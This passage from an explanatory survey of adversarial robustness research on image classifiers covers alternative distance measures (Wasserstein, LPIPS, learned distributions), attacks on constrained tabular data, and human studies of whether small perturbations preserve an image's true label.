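The uncapped attacks also missed some errors. On one ImageNet model, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the true success rate can't rise when the cap is added, and retention above 100% is a sign of a weak baseline. In a separate test on another ImageNet model, using five runs instead of one cut the capped attack's advantage from 4 points to 2.

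It also matters how the attacker applies the cap. On CIFAR-10, when Shirian and colleagues cut FMN's finished perturbations down to 16/255, only 3.8% still worked. When they enforced the same cap during the search, about 92% did. From the first test alone, they would have wrongly concluded that FMN needs large changes.

### Moving brightness between pixels

Wasserstein distance treats an image as a quantity of brightness distributed over the pixels, and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, first scale each image so that its brightness adds up to 1. If Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them, then

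distance = smallest possible Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where the amounts leaving each pixel add up to its original brightness and the amounts arriving add up to its new brightness.

Suppose eight pixels lie in a row and the four on the left each hold a quarter of the brightness. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, measured as the amount of brightness times the number of pixels it moves. Spreading the brightness evenly over all eight pixels gives a distance of 2, because half of it has to move four pixels. The order is reversed in ℓ∞ distance, which is 0.25 for the shift and 0.125 for the even spread.

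An attacker can run PGD with a Wasserstein ball in place of an ℓp ball, but projecting onto it is much harder. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full plan for moving brightness has over a million entries. Wong and colleagues allow movement only between nearby pixels and add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread the movement out and makes the problem faster to solve. Their algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, then works as follows:

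1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss.
2. Adjust the plan so that the right amount of brightness leaves each original pixel.
3. Adjust the amounts that arrive, to bring the result close to the image from step 1.
4. Adjust a price on movement to keep the total cost within the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan settles, then take another gradient step.

At a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. This attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A model with certified ℓ∞ training fell only from 66% to 61%, so part of its robustness carried over to this attack. A model trained on Wasserstein examples fell from 80.7% to 76%. The two defended models lost almost the same number of points, so most of the gap between them under attack was already present on unaltered images.

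These accuracies may be too high, because *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximate projection was sometimes too crude, which weakened the attacks. Wong and colleagues report that existing certification methods can't give useful bounds for Wasserstein balls, so a developer who adopts this distance gives up the proofs available for ℓp norms.

Scaling both images to the same total pixel intensity also makes an image identical to any uniformly darker copy, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero however dark the copy is. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) identifies flaws in the original formulation and proposes a version that applies to all images of the same dimensions.

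### Learned perceptual distance

The LPIPS distance, which Zhang and others introduced in 2018, compares what a trained image network computes from two pictures:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, square the differences, and multiply each by a weight learned from human judgements of similarity.
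4. Average over the positions and add up the layers.

If the scaled outputs at one position are (0.6, 0.8) for the original and (0.8, 0.6) for the altered image, both squared differences are 0.04. With weights of 1 and 0.5, that position contributes 0.06.

Perturbations with the same ℓ1 budget can have different LPIPS distances. On an ordinary ImageNet model, Shirian and colleagues found that a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance of APGD's examples by about 68% under the same ℓ1 budget. For FMN, a cap of 8/255 reduced it by about 38%. A test that limited LPIPS instead of ℓ1 would therefore favour spread-out perturbations. ℓ∞-trained models resist these best in the results above, so such a test might rate those models more highly than an ℓ1 test does. This prediction combines two separate experiments, because the LPIPS measurements didn't include a defended model.

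Shirian and colleagues claim only a lower measured distance, not that people would fail to notice the changes. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker may fool a learned similarity measure along with the classifier, and their objection applies to LPIPS. ℓp norms are cruder, but they can't be fooled in this way.

### A probability model of acceptable changes

A distance penalty can also be read as a statement about which altered images are likely to be acceptable. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik develop this idea in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. An attacker who minimises a · distance + c · error term is looking for the image with the highest value of

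exp(−a · distance) × exp(−c · error term)

The first factor is high for images close to the original, and the second is high for images that the model gets wrong. If the distance is the squared ℓ2 length, the first factor is a Gaussian distribution centred on the original, with a variance of 1/(2a) for each coordinate. With a = 50, the standard deviation is 0.1. With a hard budget, the first factor is instead a distribution that is constant inside the ball and zero outside it.

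A Gaussian gives equal probability to any two perturbations of the same ℓ2 length, even if one adds speckles and the other moves a digit slightly to the left. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a generative model. For MNIST, they train one on many rotated, shifted and distorted copies of a single image, so that it gives these changes a high probability. For ImageNet, they further train a diffusion model on the one photograph they want to alter. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in steps. The attack then draws samples that score well on both factors.

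On MNIST, they made 1,800 examples per method and set each method so that people still recognised the original digit in about 90% of them. These are the success rates:

| Model under attack | PGD (ℓ2) | Gaussian | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, with access to its gradients | 25.3% | 30.2% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet, using the same examples | 7.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% |
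| Certified defence, using the same examples | 10.7% | 12.3% | 39.2% |

The 100% comes from discarding samples that failed to fool the first network. The other two rows are a fairer comparison, and in them the learned distribution had roughly two or three times the Gaussian's success rate. As with Song and colleagues' generated images, the certificates remain valid. On ImageNet, an attack that changes colours more visibly did better, with an average success rate of 66.2% against models it hadn't been built on, compared with 51.6% to 59.6% for the learned distribution.

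This approach needs a separate model for every image, so testing on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would require training 10,000 models. Someone also has to choose which transformations to include in the training copies, and the resulting probabilities don't provide a common budget for comparing defences. A developer who knows which transformations were chosen can train on the same kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a game of rock-paper-scissors.

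### Data that are not images

Pixels all have the same unit, but the features of a network connection may include a duration, a number of bytes and a protocol. Suppose an attacker lengthens a connection by 1 second and adds 10 bytes. The ℓ2 distance is about 10 if the duration is in seconds and about 1,000 if it is in milliseconds. Scaling every feature to between 0 and 1 removes the units, but changing one feature by a tenth of its range may still be harder than changing another by a tenth of its range.

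In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue for ℓ0 in such cases because what matters is which features an attacker can change. Some values and combinations of values are also impossible. A connection can't use "half" of the TCP protocol, and a UDP connection can't carry TCP flags.

They learn these rules from data by starting with every rule of a certain form and deleting each one that a real example breaks. Suppose the data include the services SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. DNS over TCP breaks the rule "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH", so the algorithm deletes it. No example breaks the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP", so the algorithm keeps it, and this rule forbids SSH over UDP.

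One study tested PGD on records of network intrusions and features of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke the learned rules for valid inputs. A second algorithm then tried to repair the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, the repairs failed or removed the misclassification often enough to restore 34% of the model's accuracy. The unchanged model looked more robust because the test no longer counted impossible inputs as successful attacks.

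An attack designed for the rules did better than PGD. It changes one influential feature at a time, which keeps the ℓ0 distance small. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the repairs almost always worked. The apparent gain in robustness therefore comes partly from using an attack suited to images.

Learned rules can wrongly reject valid inputs. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from the training data alone rejected 1.7% of the real network records in the test set and 0.45% of the real websites. An attacker could use inputs like these, but an evaluation using these rules would exclude them as impossible and overstate the model's robustness.

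## Whether a small distance preserves what the image shows

Researchers use all these distances to pick out altered inputs that keep their original label. A fixed-budget test on a photograph of a horse makes sense only if every image within ε of it still shows a horse. Minimal-distortion attacks depend on the same assumption, because they treat the nearest image that changes the model's answer as an error without checking whether it still shows a horse.

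### Close images that people read differently

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the assumption into two claims. The first is that closeness is necessary for similarity, meaning that any two images that look alike lie within ε of each other. The second is that closeness is sufficient, meaning that any two images within ε look alike.

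Small rotations and shifts can move an image far from the original in ℓ2 distance without changing what it shows, so a small distance is not necessary for preserving content. In two examples, photographs of a dog and a horse moved slightly within the frame are at least 15.83 from the originals but clearly show the same animals. The closest CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are only 3.61 apart.

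To test whether a small distance is sufficient for similarity, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States. Each person saw 25 small images and chose one of ten labels for each. Different people saw the original and altered versions, and disagreement between the groups about the content would show that the two versions weren't similar. Some participants saw ordinary adversarial examples, made only to fool Mądry and colleagues' robust networks. Others saw images altered by a similar distance but designed to mislead people as well.

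For ℓ0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand while watching the network's answer. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the team used SSIM, a measure of image similarity that tends to match people's judgements. They steered the attack towards high SSIM for the ordinary examples and towards low SSIM for the misleading ones. These are the shares of answers that matched the original label:

| Norm and data set | Size of the change | Unaltered images | Made to fool the model | Made to fool people too |
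|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand edits changed about 35 of a digit's 784 pixels, and people were confident in their new readings of the digits. Both sets of altered images were at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, yet people's accuracy differed by 32 percentage points between the sets. The distance alone was therefore not enough to tell which images had kept their content.

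The CIFAR-10 budgets were large. The ℓ2 budget of 6 was twelve times the usual benchmark value, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, was about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that misleading people may be impossible with smaller budgets.

They also tested whether people named the same object, which is a weaker requirement than the common claim that nobody can see the change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey on the stronger claim, which asked 330 people whether an image had been perturbed at all. The researchers used a change of 8/255 as their example of a highly perturbed image.

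SSIM isn't a safe replacement for the ℓp norms. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a copy of it with random noise had an SSIM of only 0.77. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help either. A test that requires closeness under both ℓ2 and SSIM still excludes the shifted horse, and a test that requires closeness under just one of them still accepts every misleading image that either measure accepts.

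### When the label changes but the answer doesn't

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the true label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied such cases, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels and the model still answers "3", the model is wrong. An ordinary robustness test would count that answer as correct, because it compares the answer with the original label.

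The extreme case is a model that gives every image the same answer, so it is wrong about every image of any other class. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that resists small ℓ∞ changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding may make a 1 and a 4 identical even though people can easily tell the originals apart.

Jacobsen and colleagues made their examples from MNIST digits without using any model's gradients:

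1. Take a digit, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images, and find the version closest to the original digit.
3. Change the original digit towards that version. For ℓ∞, move the pixels within the budget. For ℓ0, change only the groups of pixels that matter, and use a generative model to judge which result looks most like the new digit.

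Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. In a follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a larger ℓ∞ budget and digits that one of them had altered by hand.

| Change to the digit | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
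| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. By that rule, Jacobsen and colleagues had counted 48% of ℓ0 attacks and 14% of ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 as successful. The higher figures for the same attacks probably count every digit whose most common label was new.

Even 14% is a problem for the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. People evidently don't read digits by rounding each pixel, so a change within that budget can alter the digit they see even though rounding would restore the original, contrary to the argument from ink. Some ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST images contain images that people read as another digit, even though the closest MNIST images of different classes are 0.88 apart, too far for the balls around them to overlap.

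Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several networks agreed with people on the digits whose labels had changed:

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust model that rounds pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

They conclude that robust training makes this kind of error more common, but the comparison with an undefended network is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ ones, about the same as the ℓ∞-trained network. The 33% in the table is also only about seven of 21 digits.

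A series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4 provides better evidence. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended one did.

A proof of robustness doesn't prevent these errors. One MNIST model was certified to give at least 87% of test digits their correct original label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-altered digits. These figures match the table of label changes, since a model that almost always keeps the original label is right only when people keep it too. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the true label stays the same within the allowed distance, and at 0.4 the true label often changes.

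### Why no single radius works

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people would put in another class. If a model gives the same answer throughout a ball around x with radius larger than ε*(x), it must be wrong somewhere in that ball, because the ball contains an image of another class.

A smaller ball avoids that error but may leave out many harmless changes. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 3 away from a digit, and a slightly shifted copy of the digit is 8 away. Robustness within a radius of 2 doesn't ensure the right answer on the shifted copy. Any radius large enough to include the copy also includes the image of the other class, so robustness within that radius ensures the wrong answer on that image.

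A better distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled image of each class and choosing the class of the nearest one. Distances that only approximate this can still be useful.

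Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with points on two spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten coordinates, and it is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one, a distance of about 0.7, by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ignored ones, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. An ordinary robustness test would find only the errors on the outer sphere.

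Models can be too robust and still score well on test images, because the test set may not include any of the images they fail on. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 may not affect that clue. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

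A modest ℓ2 change can remove a small object from a photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry using a change of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph measured 24.3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite defences that aim for robustness at 32/255 and other work in which changes of that size moved images from one class towards another. Balls of that radius around the test photographs don't overlap, so here too, measuring the distance between classes wouldn't reveal the problem.

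### How high robust accuracy can go

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the changes are much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether these changes preserve the label. They trained the model that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking given earlier, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled it. Three people from their research group labelled the attacked images, then the unaltered versions.

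On average, the raters were right about 64% of the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. If people were right about all the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then classified the 2,629 images as valid or invalid, with the AI model GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, the robust model and most of the people gave the same wrong label, such as "dog" for an altered image of a horse. The rest showed no clear object.

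They separately reached a similar limit by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitting formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. The close match with 90.46% is partly luck, because the prediction depends on which formula is used. The lowest possible loss is 0.48 in one formula and 0.52 in another, which their method converts to accuracies of about 90% and 87%.

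Perfect robustness is possible in principle on this benchmark, although Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that it isn't. Balls of radius 8/255 around the CIFAR-10 test photographs don't overlap, so a classifier could give every image in each ball the original label and score 100%. It would then label the altered horse a horse even when people see a dog. About 90% is therefore an estimate of the best score for a model that classifies images as people do, and a much higher score might be a sign of excessive invariance.

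The estimate also relies on three colleagues, who are a small and unusual sample. It depends on the model under attack too, since another model would produce a different set of invalid images. The raters saw images designed to fool a network, and images designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the test images that AutoAttack can make invalid. On the remaining 9,273 images, their model's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and people's is an estimated 96.46%. The proposal hasn't replaced the ordinary test, which compares every answer with the original label.

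The invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points between the model's score and a perfect one. In 1,902 of the model's 2,629 failures, at least some raters could still see the right object, so most of the failures are real errors. Training larger models isn't a practical way to remove them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their own model.

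### Perturbations that change human judgements

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to look for small changes that alter what people see. They used ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and four networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each network, they ran PGD at a range of budgets, including some above 30.

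A change of 30 is large by benchmark standards. Spread evenly over the image, it moves each coordinate by about 20/255. It is still much smaller than the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

In the study, 119 people took part online. In each trial, a participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations made on the ordinary network had almost no effect on the answers, even at size 30. Perturbations of the same size made on the network trained at a budget of 3 changed the answer about 90% of the time.

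Perturbations made with the robust networks could also steer people towards a chosen animal. At a budget of 30, people picked the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal, within the same distance, had no such effect.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports from the paper's supplement that, in another control, random perturbations of length 30 didn't affect people's judgements at all. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters for people, as it does for models.

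Brief viewing does not seem to be the only reason people made these mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and Bartoldson and colleagues' raters, who could take as long as they liked, still misread many images. In earlier work by Elsayed and others, however, adversarial images made using ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

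These results don't show that robust networks are a good model of human vision. A perturbation had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a separately trained robust network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared 17 models from RobustBench with human participants. On average, a model's categorization matched a participant's on 67.3% of the images, while two participants' categorizations matched on 81.3%. The study used images designed to make other models disagree, so the match rates on ordinary photographs may be higher.

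### What a minimal distance measures in a robust model

If a model classified every image as people do, a minimal-distortion attack on it would still succeed on every image, because the attack only requires the model's label to change. The attack would produce an image at distance ε*(x) that people would also assign to a different class, so the model would have made no error.

A larger distance is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which people's answer changes. Suppose that, along the line from a digit to the nearest image of another class, this happens at a distance of 3. Model A's prediction changes at 1, B's at 3 and C's at 5. A is wrong between 1 and 3, C is wrong between 3 and 5, and B makes no error on that line. Yet C would have the highest mean distance and be the only model to pass a test at a budget of 4.

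*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a case that seems close to B. PGD began to succeed against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of about 4, where it deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3. But the post warns that attacks that don't rely on gradients may succeed with changes that mean nothing to people, as several other attacks on the same network have done.

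For current models that classify photographs, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer probably still produces an error in most cases. The people in Gaziv and colleagues' study needed larger perturbations than the networks did to change their answers. AutoAttack also tends to use its whole budget, so a minimal-distortion attack on Bartoldson and colleagues' model would probably leave more than 1,902 of the images valid. As models improve, more of the smallest successful perturbations will change the image's true class, and researchers will have to look at the images to tell which ones do.

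### Who decides what an image shows

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes that adversarial examples "aren't machine-checkable". A program can search for an image that raises the loss, but people decide whether that image still looks normal. When the definition uses a fixed bound, an exact solver such as Reluplex can, for small networks, either find an adversarial example or report that there is none, so the post's claim that no program can do this isn't quite right for that definition. A certificate can also rule out a change of answer within a ball. Neither the solver nor the certificate can check whether every image in the ball still deserves the original label.

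A small distance budget is a reasonable substitute for human judgement when the model is weak, but it becomes less reliable as the model gets stronger or the budget grows. For Gaziv and colleagues' ordinary network, people's answers barely changed even at a distance of 30. For the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, about 7% of the test images became invalid. For MNIST at 0.4, people changed the label of 37% of the digits altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand.

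Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In Jacobsen and colleagues' study, participants reached no consensus on 18 of the 100 digits altered in ℓ0. The count of invalid images also depends on the rule researchers use to combine several answers into one label. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own.

Agreeing on a voting rule would not settle the disagreement about Gaziv and colleagues' images. When people call an altered photograph of a cat a dog, one view is that the picture now shows a dog, and another is that it still shows a cat and the people are mistaken. Tramèr and colleagues take people's answers as the true label. Goodfellow's definition instead compares the model's answer with the correct one, because people can fall for illusions. The first view is persuasive for a handwritten digit, since a digit is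 whatever its readers take it to be. For a photograph of a real animal, either view is reasonable, and whether the model has made an error depends on which one a researcher adopts.

Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with people alongside any measure of distance. Such a check can take fairly little work if people look only at the successful attacks. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, three raters would have to give 7,887 answers in total. But that would reveal only the successful attacks that changed what the image shows. To find images that changed in this way while the model kept its old answer, people would also have to look at the other 7,371 images.
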